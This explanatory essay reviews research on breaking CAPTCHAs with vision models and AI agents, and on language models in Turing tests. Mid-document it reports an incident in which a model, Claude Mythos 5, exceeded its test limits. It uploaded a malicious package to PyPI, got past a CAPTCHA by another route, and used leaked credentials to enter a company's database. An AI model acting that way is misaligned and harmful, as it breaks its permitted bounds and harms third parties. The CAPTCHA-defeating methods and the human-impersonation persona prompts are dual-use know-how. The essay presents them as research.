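People scored between 50% and 85% and programs between 85% and 100%, but they never took the same test. The gap therefore only suggests that programs had overtaken people on every type of CAPTCHA for which both figures exist. The program scores come from different teams that attacked different puzzles, some of them years earlier, and papers about breaking CAPTCHAs usually report successes. For distorted text, the speed and the accuracy come from two separate papers, and the 99.8% accuracy is Google's result on its own old puzzles, which Searles and colleagues did not use.

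Some of the human figures also need careful interpretation. For distorted text, the researchers gave each image to three people and counted how often at least two agreed, rather than checking answers against a key. The low figure of 50% is for partly masked letters, and it rises to 73% if capital and small letters count as the same. Ignoring case also raises agreement on the simplest images from 84% to 93%. The checkbox figures of 71% and 85% match the shares of participants to whom Google showed only a checkbox, on its strict and easy settings respectively. Google asked the others for more evidence, so they had probably not failed to tick a box.

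On reCAPTCHA's image puzzles, the program scored 85% and people 81%, a gap too small to mean much when they were not given the same puzzles. The gap on hCaptcha's, 98% for the program against 71–81% for people, is more convincing. But a puzzle can't separate people from programs even if they only tie, and setting several in a row does not help once the programs are ahead.

### A perfect score on reCAPTCHA

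Researchers began attacking reCAPTCHA's image grids soon after Google introduced them. In 2016, *I'm Not a Human*, which Polakis co-wrote, reported an automated attack that solved 70.78% of them, taking 19 seconds each. Two years later, in the talk *In Deep Trouble*, Polakis said it now seemed "unrealistic" to distinguish people from bots by straightforward tasks.

In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) of ETH Zurich took a version of YOLO, a freely available family of programs for recognising objects in images, and trained it further on about 14,000 labelled pictures. They reported that their bot solved reCAPTCHA on Google's demonstration page with a 100% success rate, and concluded that "we are now officially in the age beyond captchas".

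The 100% means the bot eventually got through in every session, not that it answered every puzzle correctly. Its image classifier put 82.4% of test pictures in the right category at the first attempt. The bot also skipped some puzzles because one of its models could not recognise four of the 13 kinds of object. Plesner and colleagues contrast their result with the 68–71% of earlier attacks, but Polakis's team counted single puzzles. A program that solves 70.78% of puzzles and needs only one success would get in within four attempts 99.3% of the time. Much of the apparent progress from 71% to 100% could therefore come from counting sessions instead of puzzles.

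Plesner and colleagues also compared the bot with a person working under the same conditions. The bot needed an average of 2.71 puzzles per session and the person needed 3.50. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), and they inferred that people and bots need about the same number. But they tested only one person, so the result is weak evidence about people in general. The puzzles also differed. The person mostly got grids in which new pictures replace the ones already clicked, and always had to solve at least two puzzles, while the bot mostly got fixed grids and sometimes needed only one.

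Cookies and browsing history made a much larger difference. With those from a real person's browser, the bot needed an average of 2.71 puzzles per session and 8 in the worst session. Without them, it needed an average of 8.38 and a maximum of 58. The image-recognition software was the same in both cases, so the number of puzzles was not a reliable measure of how well the bot recognised images.

Signals about the connection could stop the bot completely. In an early trial, all its visits came from a single network address. It passed about 20 times, and then reCAPTCHA gave it one puzzle after another until the researchers gave up at around 200. Under other conditions, reCAPTCHA never blocked it. Plesner later told Live Science that many of reCAPTCHA's safeguards had less to do with whether you can solve the puzzle than with "how you solve it".

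The study is still good evidence about machine vision, because it showed that free software on ordinary equipment could recognise buses and bicycles in grainy photographs well enough to pass a test that millions of websites used to keep programs out. But the 82.4% measures that ability better than the 100%, because it comes from pictures with known answers and does not depend on how Google rated the visitor.

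### CAPTCHAs as a cost

Defenders of CAPTCHAs can accept all of these results. Motoyama and colleagues had already argued in 2010 that a CAPTCHA does its job if it reduces an attacker's profits enough, whoever or whatever solves it. Sites can also combine it with other checks. Google was by then asking some people who opened several accounts to confirm by text message, and the researchers heard that Gmail accounts, which had sold for $8 per 1,000 on the black market, had become hard to find at any price. Such checks cost more and annoy customers more than CAPTCHAs do, so it makes sense to save them for visitors who have passed a CAPTCHA and then done something suspicious.

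Google now describes its own product in similar terms. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) presents a new challenge that requires a person to scan a QR code, and describes this as a way to make automated fraud "economically unviable".

Others thought the price of solving CAPTCHAs was too low to deter attackers. Krebs on Security (2012) called CAPTCHAs an ineffective way to prevent automated sign-ups as long as people would solve them for pennies a day. This is true of attackers who earn a lot from each account, but not of those who earn almost nothing, such as someone posting advertisements on blogs that hardly anyone reads. Motoyama and colleagues thought a CAPTCHA alone might be enough to protect such a blog.

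CAPTCHAs also take up ordinary visitors' time. Searles and colleagues paid their participants about $8 an hour. At that rate, the nine seconds people took to solve the simplest distorted text are worth about two cents, or 20 times what the cheapest services charged for a solution in 2010. People took 27% longer on average when the CAPTCHA interrupted another task, and older people tended to be slower. In the follow-up study, 174 of the 574 people who started gave up before the end, although they were being paid to finish. The burden is tolerable mainly because an honest visitor needs only one account, while a spammer needs thousands.

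The argument from cost is a sound defence of CAPTCHAs for security, but accepting it means giving up the idea that a CAPTCHA marks something machines cannot do. A CAPTCHA can fail to stop abuse even when no program can solve it, as often happened in 2010, when abusers paid people to solve them. It can also keep deterring abuse after programs can solve it, if running them costs more than the abuse earns. How much automated traffic a site keeps out therefore depends on wages, the price of computing and how strict the site's threshold is, as well as on how good the programs are.

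## AI agents meet CAPTCHAs, 2025–2026

Before 2025, researchers usually beat CAPTCHAs with programs written or trained for the purpose. An AI agent is a general-purpose model that operates a web browser or other software. It receives a screenshot, clicks, drags or types, and then receives a new screenshot showing the result. People use agents to book tickets and fill in forms, and sometimes a CAPTCHA blocks them. An agent's CAPTCHA score might therefore be evidence of its general abilities, which a purpose-built solver's score can't be.

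### Twenty kinds of puzzle

Researchers who tested agents on websites had mostly discarded pages with CAPTCHAs. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested agents only on CAPTCHAs. It used 225 puzzles of 20 types, modelled on commercial ones, with tasks such as dragging a jigsaw piece, aligning a slider, counting objects or clicking icons in a given order. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles, while the best agent, which used OpenAI's o3, solved 40.0%. Agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved 25%. An agent using OpenAI's older o1 cost the most to run and solved 5%.

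The gap between people and agents is wide, but the ranking of the agents is unreliable. Each agent attempted each type of puzzle only once, so o3's score of 40% means it solved eight puzzles out of 20, three more than the models that scored 25%. The 95% confidence interval for o3's score runs from about 19% to 64%.

The size of the gap also depends on which puzzles the researchers chose. Luo and colleagues left out distorted text and simple picture classification because ordinary programs could already solve them, and looked for puzzles that people find easy and agents find hard. Open CaptchaWorld is therefore a gap test. It can reveal particular weaknesses, but agents' average score would have been higher if the researchers had kept the puzzles they left out.

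Luo and colleagues also asked people and models how many steps each puzzle took. For a puzzle that required clicking four icons in order, a person counted three steps and o3 counted five, because o3 listed memorising the order and checking the screen as separate steps. The researchers call this overthinking, and it may be, but the count also depends on how finely someone divides the same actions.

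### Ten families of puzzle on a clean page

A larger test followed in June 2026, when Song, Su and colleagues gave eight models ten families of puzzle in *HLL* (short for "Humanity's Last Line of Verification"). Some used distorted text, sliders or jigsaws, while others required the models to restore scrambled tiles, rearrange a board or choose the patch missing from a picture. The researchers could make a puzzle harder, surround it with irrelevant or misleading content, or check how the agent had reached its answer.

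| Model | Clean page, ten families | Cluttered page, ten families | Answer only, eight families | Answer and process, eight families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 65.8% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 51.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 29.6% | 5.0% |

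The other three models solved between 9% and 20% of the puzzles on clean pages.

Opus 4.6 solved more than 95% of the puzzles in eight of the ten families, but only 63% of those that required rearranging a board and 55.5% of those that required clicking icons in order. There were also large differences between models that the averages don't show. GPT-5.4 solved 98% of the puzzles that asked for pictures in a given category, compared with 73% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Gemini solved 88% of the board puzzles and GPT-5.4 only 61.5%. Four of the five models in the table read every distorted word correctly.

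The best score rose from 40% in Open CaptchaWorld to 90% in HLL a year later. Agents had certainly improved, but the two tests used different puzzles, so comparing the scores doesn't show by how much. HLL's main results also don't include a human pass rate, so they can't show whether Opus 4.6 had caught up with people.

Irrelevant content lowered most scores, though GPT-5.4's average barely changed, and its success rate on slider puzzles rose from 68.5% to 100%. The irrelevant content is unlikely to have helped, so such a large rise on one type of puzzle probably reflects chance or differences between the puzzles.

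Harder puzzles had a larger effect. Song and colleagues made harder versions of five puzzle families, for example by requiring more exact alignment or adding more confusing alternatives. Opus 4.6's average on these families fell from 97.8% to 62.0%, GPT-5.4's from 79.2% to 37.0%, and Gemini's from 73.7% to 24.0%. Gemini aligned 92% of the ordinary sliders but none of the hard ones. A designer could use such puzzles to keep these models out, but only if people can still solve them, and people eventually did worse than programs at reading distorted letters.

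### Solving a puzzle and behaving like a person

In the last column of the table, a right answer is no longer enough. For each puzzle, HLL computes

success = (answer is correct) × (process is valid)

where each term is 1 or 0. The process is valid if the record of the agent's actions fits the way the puzzle is supposed to be solved. Depending on the family, the rules check whether the agent really used the controls on the page, whether its clicks and drags look plausible, whether it kept repeating the same mistake and whether every move was legal.

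With this check, Opus 4.6 dropped from first place to third, behind Gemini and GPT-5.4, and its score fell by 64 percentage points. It had restored 96.5% of the scrambled tiles when only the answer counted, but none passed the validator. Its success with sliders fell from 98% to 10%. Its success on boards, where a player can only advance by legal moves, hardly fell.

The pictures required the same understanding in both conditions, so poor vision can't explain these losses. Opus 4.6 could work out where the pieces belonged but did not move them there in the expected way. Websites have good reason to check this, because the record of clicks and drags is a clue to who is visiting. But when the test is used to measure ability, the check adds a requirement that has little to do with solving the puzzle, much as Turing's machine had to make mistakes in arithmetic to pass for a person.

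Song and colleagues argue that the check measures a separate ability to carry out a process properly. They are partly right, because some of the rules require a continuous drag, and an agent that can't produce one would also have trouble with drawing software. But an agent may also fail because it took a sensible route that the rule designers hadn't foreseen, and the success rate doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of failure.

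Some models also scored higher with the check than without it. Sonnet 4.6 rose from 15% to 40% on missing patches, and GPT-5.4 from 36.5% to 50% on tiles. This shouldn't happen, because a model can't succeed with the check unless its answer is correct, so the puzzles or the agents' behaviour must have varied a good deal between the two conditions. GPT-5.4's 2.5-point lead over Opus 4.6 is therefore too small to matter, but this variation can't account for a fall from 88.0% to 23.8%.

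Song and colleagues concluded that agents could not yet reliably replace people on protected websites. Within three months, OpenAI released a model that was much better at using computers.

### Forty-eight levels and one odd shape

On 7 September 2026, Sharif Shameem of OpenAI showed the company's new GPT-6 Astra completing all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a web game by Neal Agarwal. The game begins with familiar CAPTCHAs. In later levels, according to 爱范儿's Chinese report *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (2026), the player must find a hidden cartoon character, repeat a sequence on a soundboard, draw a perfect circle, park a car and break up with a girlfriend. Players who finish the game receive a certificate of humanity.

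Agarwal's game is a parody, and many people get stuck on it. One player wrote that level nine "seems impossible" in a comment under Bonte (2025), in *i'm not a robot [browser]*, a game designer's blog post about the game. Financial News' *'I'm Not a Robot' (OpenAI Astra)* (2026) reported that websites currently use most of the game's puzzles to filter out bots, but this can't be true of the puzzle that involves parking a car. Astra passed a test that some people fail and that no website uses for security.

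The run is still impressive, because the levels require an agent to recognise an object, turn that into an exact mouse position, remember what it has already done and notice whether the last action worked, all in sequence. In the levels that involve rhythm, the page keeps changing while the model is reasoning, so a slow agent acts on an outdated picture. The most detailed analysis, *Astra 非机器人验证 48 关全通，再见 reCAPTCHA！* from the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, makes this point and also explains why 48 out of 48 is not a proper benchmark result. Shameem did not disclose the software around the model, or whether Astra saw only the screen or could also read the page's code. Prima Games' *How to Beat I'm Not a Robot* is a complete walkthrough, so some of the solutions may also have been available to the model.

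OpenAI's standard tests provide better evidence of the same abilities. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which measures whether a model can find the right place to click in a screenshot, Astra scored 92.7%, compared with 76.9% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On OSWorld 2.0, a set of longer computer tasks, Astra scored 72.6% and Sol scored 65.7%. Astra also cut the time for a simulated task from about 75 minutes to about 40.

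The same week, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, released a transcript that gave a very different impression. Anthropic had been investigating incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. One involved Claude Mythos 5, a powerful model to which the company restricts access. The testers had told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. It decided to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository of Python software. That required an account, and registering one meant getting past a CAPTCHA.

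Hundreds of the transcript's 1,022 pages deal with CAPTCHAs, according to *Anthropic виявляє, що шахрайські агенти ШІ ненавидять CAPTCHA* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. Mythos 5 immediately read a picture of the letters "VyQbT", but it could not complete a check by hCaptcha, a commercial CAPTCHA service. Another report, quoted by the security expert Bruce Schneier in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (2026), describes a puzzle that asked for the shape that did not match the others. The model went over the same images repeatedly, questioning each conclusion, until the challenge expired. At one point it also did not detect that the CAPTCHA had opened in a new window.

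According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 nevertheless got its account by finding a disposable email address that PyPI would accept. It then published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. It had written the malicious package with little trouble. Anyone who had judged Mythos 5 by its efforts to pick out a shape would have badly underestimated its abilities.

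The two events don't conflict, although Schneier, who set them side by side, remarked, "It's hard to know what to believe right now." The models came from different companies, and Mythos 5's run took place before 30 July, when Anthropic first disclosed it. A commercial CAPTCHA can expire and can take account of how the visitor behaves, whereas Agarwal designed his levels to entertain people who have time to keep trying. Shameem had a success to show, while Anthropic released its transcript because of the attack, and readers then noticed the trouble with the CAPTCHA. Neither episode provides a success rate, and a fair comparison would need both models to attempt the same puzzles many times under the same conditions.

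### Detectors that hardly use puzzles

An agent that can solve every puzzle may still be blocked from a website. Other services now rely mostly on behaviour signals, as reCAPTCHA did earlier, and many visitors never see a picture puzzle. Wikipedia switched to hCaptcha in 2026, and 爱范儿 reports that only about one user in a thousand gets a visual challenge. Turnstile, a rival product from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, runs small tests in the visitor's browser, but it can reject a program that completes them if other evidence about the visit looks suspicious.

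In an October 2026 comparison of commercial bot detectors, hCaptcha and Turnstile missed most AI agents, while reCAPTCHA v3 caught most. The comparison came from a company that sells one of the detectors, so it had an interest in the outcome. The catch rates also mean little without the share of real people each detector turned away.

Even if the ranking is right, it is almost no evidence of how intelligent the agents are. ReCAPTCHA v3 has no puzzle, so an agent can't fail it by misunderstanding one.

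Many of these agents are doing what a person asked them to do. According to 爱范儿, Cloudflare's estimate of bots' share of internet traffic rose from about 30% in July 2025 to 60% in 2026. Some of that traffic is spam and scraping, but some comes from assistants doing things like checking train times for their users. A website that correctly identifies such an assistant as a machine and blocks it may lose a customer.

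### What goes into a score

A small experiment at Bern University of Applied Sciences helps to separate abilities that a CAPTCHA tests together, such as perception and pointer control. Pogorelec (2026), in *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer*, describes how two researchers tested models on three kinds of puzzle. In one, the visitor had to click the only ring with a gap on a screen full of coloured rings. The models mostly failed, but their explanations were often right. One correctly described the target as a cyan ring in the lower centre of the screen, then gave coordinates that missed it. The middling models on HLL made the same kind of error, identifying the right object but clicking or dragging to slightly the wrong place.

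Another puzzle required selecting the squares that contained insects in a nine-square grid. Grok found the insects but misnumbered the squares, and once chose square ten, which did not exist. When the researchers turned on its reasoning mode, it went from solving almost none of the same grids to nearly all of them. A score can therefore depend heavily on a setting unrelated to vision.

The third puzzle was to rotate part of a photograph until it lined up with the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved seven out of ten, taking 67 seconds, while GPT-4o and Grok each solved one, about what guessing among the eight possible positions would achieve. A short conventional script solved all ten in 0.006 seconds each. When the models could use the script, GPT-4o and Grok accepted its answers and scored 100%. Gemini, which had done best without the script, now finished last because it relied too much on its own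 visual judgment, overruling the script and losing a fifth of its score. In one case the picture lined up best at about 129 degrees, but the website accepted only multiples of 45. Gemini rejected the script's correct answer of 135 because the picture still looked slightly crooked.

Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* tested three models on reCAPTCHA's image puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 60% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%, but GPT-5 did much worse because it reasoned for so long that the challenges kept expiring. Longer reasoning had helped Grok with the insects, where the extra time did no harm. If Google had allowed more time, GPT-5 would have scored higher without being any more capable.

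Finally, passing a CAPTCHA requires a model to try and to keep trying. A model that declines to solve one gets the same zero as a model that can't, and a less persistent model than Mythos 5 would have abandoned PyPI's registration page long before it got an account. Mythos 5 ran without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released products. Anthropic found that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a publicly available model, would have blocked all three of the main incidents. Willingness also differs between models without any safeguards. When Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

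A distorted word mostly tests perception, a slider mostly tests control, and a grid with a deadline also tests speed. A model's average score over many puzzles depends on how many of each kind the designers included, so two models can swap ranks when the mix changes, even if neither has improved.

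## Language models take the Turing test, 2023–2026

Large language models, which learn to write from huge amounts of text, renewed interest in Turing's conversational test. Earlier programs had needed a character, such as a paranoid patient or a foreign schoolboy, to excuse their failure to follow a conversation, but a language model can usually follow one. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers ran trials whose results look contradictory. In one, 97% of judges identified the machine, while in another only 27% did. The trials differed in their prompts, rules and judges as well as their models.

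### Ten million guesses

In 2023 the Israeli company AI21 Labs released a two-party test as an online game. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reports that over 1.5 million people played it in the first month and made more than ten million guesses. Each player chatted for two minutes with either another player or a bot, then guessed which it was. The two sides took turns writing messages of up to 100 characters, with 20 seconds for each, so each side usually sent only four or five.

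The bots ran on several language models, including GPT-4. Each bot had a persona prompt describing the character to play. One was Maria, a witty 42-year-old production worker from Rio de Janeiro, who never used capital letters, was bad at maths and refused to answer factual questions. AI21 supplied some bots with local news and weather, delayed their replies to imitate typing, and had some leave the chat if a player was offensive.

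Players in two-minute chats correctly guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot 68% of the time. Jannai and colleagues compared this with Turing's forecast of 70%, but the 68% includes chats between two people. Players were right in 73% of those chats and 60% of chats with bots, so they judged bots human only 40% of the time, far less often than the 73% for people. These rates give a d′, a measure of how well players distinguished the two, of about 0.87. Even in such short chats, players could tell bots from people moderately well.

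The game's huge sample makes these figures precise, but it doesn't correct for the odd design. Players had no fixed roles, and many pretended to be bots for fun. Variants of "As an AI language model" were among the most common phrases in messages from humans. When a bot wrote nonsense, players often decided that it was a person imitating a bot badly. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) lists this role-playing among the experiment's flaws. The role-playing probably did little to lower people's scores, though, because partners recognised players who used such bot-like phrases as human 75.3% of the time, slightly more often than average.

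Many players treated spelling mistakes as a sign of a human, but AI21 had told some bots to make them. In chats where a player commented on spelling, players identified bots only 54.7% of the time.

### GPT-4 and the 50% mark

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, also began with a public online game, which gave players five minutes. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), GPT-4 with its most successful prompt convinced 49.7% of judges over 855 games that it was human. Jones and Bergen then adapted this prompt for a controlled two-party experiment, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024). They randomly assigned 500 people either to act as a human witness or to question one witness, human or machine, for five minutes. The prompt told the models to play a young person who used slang, misspelt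 some words, didn't take the game very seriously and knew little about languages or maths.

Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time, GPT-3.5 50%, ELIZA 22% and real people 67%. Jones and Bergen concluded that GPT-4 had passed, because 54% was not significantly different from 50%. They argued that 50% matters in practice because, below it, people online can recognise a machine more often than not.

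This standard differs from Turing's proposed comparison with people. The paper's title overstates its result, because the judges called people human significantly more often than GPT-4. As a group, they could therefore distinguish the two, though poorly. Their ability to tell each system from a person, measured as d′, was about 0.34 for GPT-4 and 1.21 for ELIZA.

The experiment also found no significant difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, although GPT-4 was much more capable and the researchers had expected it to do better. Passing for a casual young person in a five-minute chat evidently did not require most of GPT-4's added abilities. In a later two-party test, judges took GPT-4o for a human 77% of the time when it was given a persona.

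### Judges catch the older models

In two early trials in the three-party format, judges usually identified the model. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with no time limit, in which judges identified GPT-4 Turbo in 36 of 37 games. When men imitated women in the benchmark games, judges were right in only 16 of 37, so GPT-4 Turbo did far worse than the men it had to match. Rahimov and colleagues describe a smaller trial by Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría, in which judges questioned ChatGPT-4 and a person over WhatsApp for about seven minutes and identified the model in nine games out of ten.

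Temtsin and colleagues attribute their different conclusion to the unlimited time. Their judges took 14 minutes on average, and only four of all 74 games ended within five minutes. Game length did not predict whether the judge was right, but judges made only one mistake in the 37 games against the model, which left little to predict. The prompt may have mattered as much as the time. It told GPT-4 Turbo to answer in formal language, in no more than two sentences, while frequently making grammatical errors. Jones and Bergen's persona wrote casually, as most people do in online chats.

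### The three-party study of 2025–2026

Jones and Bergen (2026) then used the three-party format in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They released the study as a preprint in March 2025, and *PNAS* published it in May 2026 with an additional, longer experiment.

The first participants were 126 undergraduates, who received course credit. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 158 paid workers from the recruitment website Prolific. Each participant played eight rounds, four as judge and four as human witness. Judges had five minutes to question a person and a machine in two side-by-side chat windows. The 1,023 games had a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

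The main models tested were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. The researchers gave both a basic prompt explaining that they were taking part in a Turing test and had to convince the judge they were human, along with the rules of the game and some recent news. In some games, they also gave the models the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They had chosen this persona and the two models after trying five prompts and seven models. For comparison, they included ELIZA and GPT-4o without a persona.

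| Machine | Games | Win rate, undergraduates | Win rate, Prolific | Win rate, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 254 | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 247 | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 123 | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 141 | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 133 | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 125 | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Adding a few lines about what kind of person to play doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Without those lines, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA with either group of judges, even though it was plainly better at conversation.

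The students were better than the Prolific workers at identifying every machine, perhaps because they were questioning other students and could ask about campus life and current slang. The difference is especially important for LLaMa-3.1 with a persona, which students judged to be human 45% of the time and Prolific workers 65%. The overall rate of 56% suggests near-equality with people, but neither group's rate was close to it.

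### Why "indistinguishable" is hard to prove

If judges in a three-party test cannot tell a machine from a person, they should pick the machine as the human in half its games. A null result, in which an experiment detects no difference from 50%, doesn't prove that the true rate is exactly 50%, and a small experiment may miss even a large difference.

Suppose a machine would win 30% of its games in the long run, and a trial consists of 20 games. Researchers using the usual 5% standard can conclude that it is worse than a person only if it wins five games or fewer. That happens in just 42% of such trials, so the machine would "pass" the other 58% despite being clearly worse than people.

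More games solve this problem but not the problem of inattentive judges. If bored judges picked at random, any program would look human, however large the trial. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for this. If all the judges had been guessing, ELIZA would have won about half its games, but it won only 23%. Even if every one of those wins came from a guess, no more than 46% of the judges could have been guessing, because a guessing judge would pick ELIZA half the time.

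ELIZA is a limited check, because judges who could spot a very crude program might still have missed the subtler differences between people and a modern model.

GPT-4.5 with a persona won 185 of 254 games, or 73%. The 95% confidence interval is about 67% to 78%, so the result does not rest on a failure to detect a difference from chance. No judge met it more than once, so a few gullible judges could not have produced many of these wins. Random guessing cannot explain them either, since it pulls every score towards 50%.

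But a machine that wins 73% of its games is, strictly speaking, distinguishable from people. A judge who always identified the witness that seemed less human as the person would have been right 73% of the time. The conversations must therefore have contained a consistent difference between GPT-4.5 and the people, which most judges interpreted the wrong way. The judges received no feedback after each game, so they had no chance to learn of their mistake.

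Rahimov and colleagues, writing about the similar two-party experiment, argue that a machine should never beat people at being human, so a result above 50% shows the test went wrong. Jones and Bergen reply that judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people behave, and a machine can fit that idea better than a particular person does. One person may also seem more human than another. This explanation of the score is convincing, and it means the test measures agreement with judges' expectations rather than similarity to people. The two can differ, as when judges took Cynthia Clay, a human participant, for a machine in 1991.

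### Fifteen minutes

The most obvious objection to the study was that five minutes is too short, so Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment. In it, 205 Prolific workers played 396 games of exactly 15 minutes, with a median of 44 messages per game across both conversations. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers gave the same persona to GPT-5.

GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59%), LLaMa-3.1 won 56% and ELIZA won 17%. Neither GPT-5 nor LLaMa-3.1 did worse than people. GPT-5 may have done slightly better, but the evidence is marginal, with a 95% interval for its win rate of about 51% to 67%.

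Because the model also changed, GPT-5's lower score cannot show whether the extra time would have helped judges against GPT-4.5. LLaMa-3.1 is a better comparison because Prolific workers judged it at both lengths. In the longer conversations, its win rate fell from 65% to 56%, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. The extra time may have helped judges, but there were too few games to be sure. Temtsin and colleagues had recommended a limit of 14 to 23 minutes for tests against the 50% standard, so the new experiment only just met their objection about time.

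### The Finnish trial

The American results might not hold in a language with much less training text. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail a test in Finnish. They thought the large gap between formal and spoken Finnish would expose it, especially as Finns use AI a lot.

Thirty-six people completed the trial, each judging one game while serving as the human witness in another. A judge sent each question to a person and to the model, saw both answers together, and guessed which came from the person. After at least three questions, the judge gave a final verdict. Games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes.

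The researchers described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a persona prompt. The model invented a Finnish student or worker between 18 and 35 who writes quickly on a phone, forgets details, is sometimes evasive and tries to seem ordinary rather than intelligent. The researchers added only an instruction to make each answer about as long as the human's. This stopped judges from using length as a clue, but also gave the model some help that a human impostor would not normally have.

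At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were so unsure that the researchers counted them as undecided. The researchers had decided in advance that the model would pass if the result was not significantly different from chance, and it did.

The sample is too small for this to mean much. Seventeen correct verdicts out of 36 is 47%, with a 95% margin calculated as follows:

1.96 × √(0.47 × 0.53 / 36) ≈ 0.16

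The true accuracy could therefore be anywhere from about 31% to 63%, so the trial doesn't show whether Finns would usually identify the model or usually mistake it for the human, as the Americans did with GPT-4.5. Leaving out the undecided judges raises the measured accuracy to 52% but slightly widens the margin of error. If judges could identify the model 65% of the time, a trial of this size would fail to detect that ability about half the time. The American trial had seven times as many games against GPT-4.5, and its margin was about a third as large.

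The judges also made 178 guesses after individual questions, which provide somewhat better evidence. They got 66 right and 70 wrong, and were undecided on 42. Segersven and Henttonen scored each judge by subtracting wrong guesses from right ones and dividing by the total, so that 1 means always right and −1 always wrong. The average was −0.03, with a 95% interval of about −0.21 to 0.15. Judges may still have been able to recognise the model slightly better than chance, but probably not much better.

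Judges' reasons help to explain why they did no better. The researchers sorted the guesses by strategy and calculated the same kind of score for each:

| What the judge relied on | Guesses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
| Language, such as slang, grammar and typing errors | 58 | −0.35 |
| Known abilities and limits of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
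| Physical or local experience | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Judges who relied on language made about 20 more wrong guesses than right ones. Among the other 120 guesses, about 16 more were right than wrong. The answers therefore contained useful clues, and the overall result was close to chance partly because good and bad strategies cancelled out.

Colloquial Finnish was the worst clue for identifying the human. In 23 cases, a judge chose an answer as human because it sounded colloquial. Two of those choices were right, 15 were wrong and six were undecided. One judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One answer recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The other lacked a comma and used *mee*, a colloquial form of the verb "to go". The judge picked the second as human because of how it was written,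 although the first gave more specific advice.

In earlier imitation games between groups of people, language had been the most reliable clue because outsiders struggled to imitate local speech. The Finnish judges relied on the same clue to judge a machine that had learnt the local style. Some players of AI21's game had made the same mistake with spelling errors three years earlier.

### Does it count as a pass?

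People who disagree about these results may be disagreeing about different things. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, distinguishes those who think language models have not passed the test from those who think they have passed but are not intelligent. The dispute over whether they have passed is about the rules of the test, and it centres on the American study.

Critics object that ordinary people are poor judges of machines. Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently improved judges' accuracy. But participants rated their own knowledge, and the researchers did not specifically recruit experts. They acknowledge that some people might still identify the models reliably, particularly if they practised with feedback. Using ordinary people follows Turing's 1952 description, in which he said that the judge "should not be expert"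 about machines, but it does not show how the models would have done against the best available judges. Some researchers also want tests with conversations lasting hours, which Jones and Bergen agree could be harder to pass.

The persona prompt is a more difficult issue. Temtsin and colleagues noticed that the one used in 2024 resembled Eugene Goostman, whose age and nationality had excused his mistakes. They suggested that GPT-4 succeeded through similar social engineering. Jones and Bergen reply that every program, including ELIZA, depends on human instructions, and that developers could train a model to behave the same way without a prompt. They add that an excuse for mistakes is not enough in a three-party test, because the machine has to seem more human than the real person it is compared with.

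These replies justify saying that a model with a persona can pass, but the score then measures the model and the prompt together. GPT-4.5 had already been told that it was in a Turing test and had to seem human, yet it did not work out how to behave on its own. Bergen similarly said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able "to figure out what it would take".

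A later model may be able to do this too, since ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own persona in the Finnish trial. But it was asked to write a prompt for an impostor, which may be easier than working out a strategy while playing the game. The trial also didn't test the model without a persona, so it's unclear how much difference the prompt made.

A bonus for correct answers might also have made people try harder. Rahimov and colleagues point out that the American study offered none and didn't test whether participants understood the instructions. Participants also switched between the roles of judge and witness, which could have confused them. These critics take ELIZA's 23% as a sign that something was wrong with the conditions.

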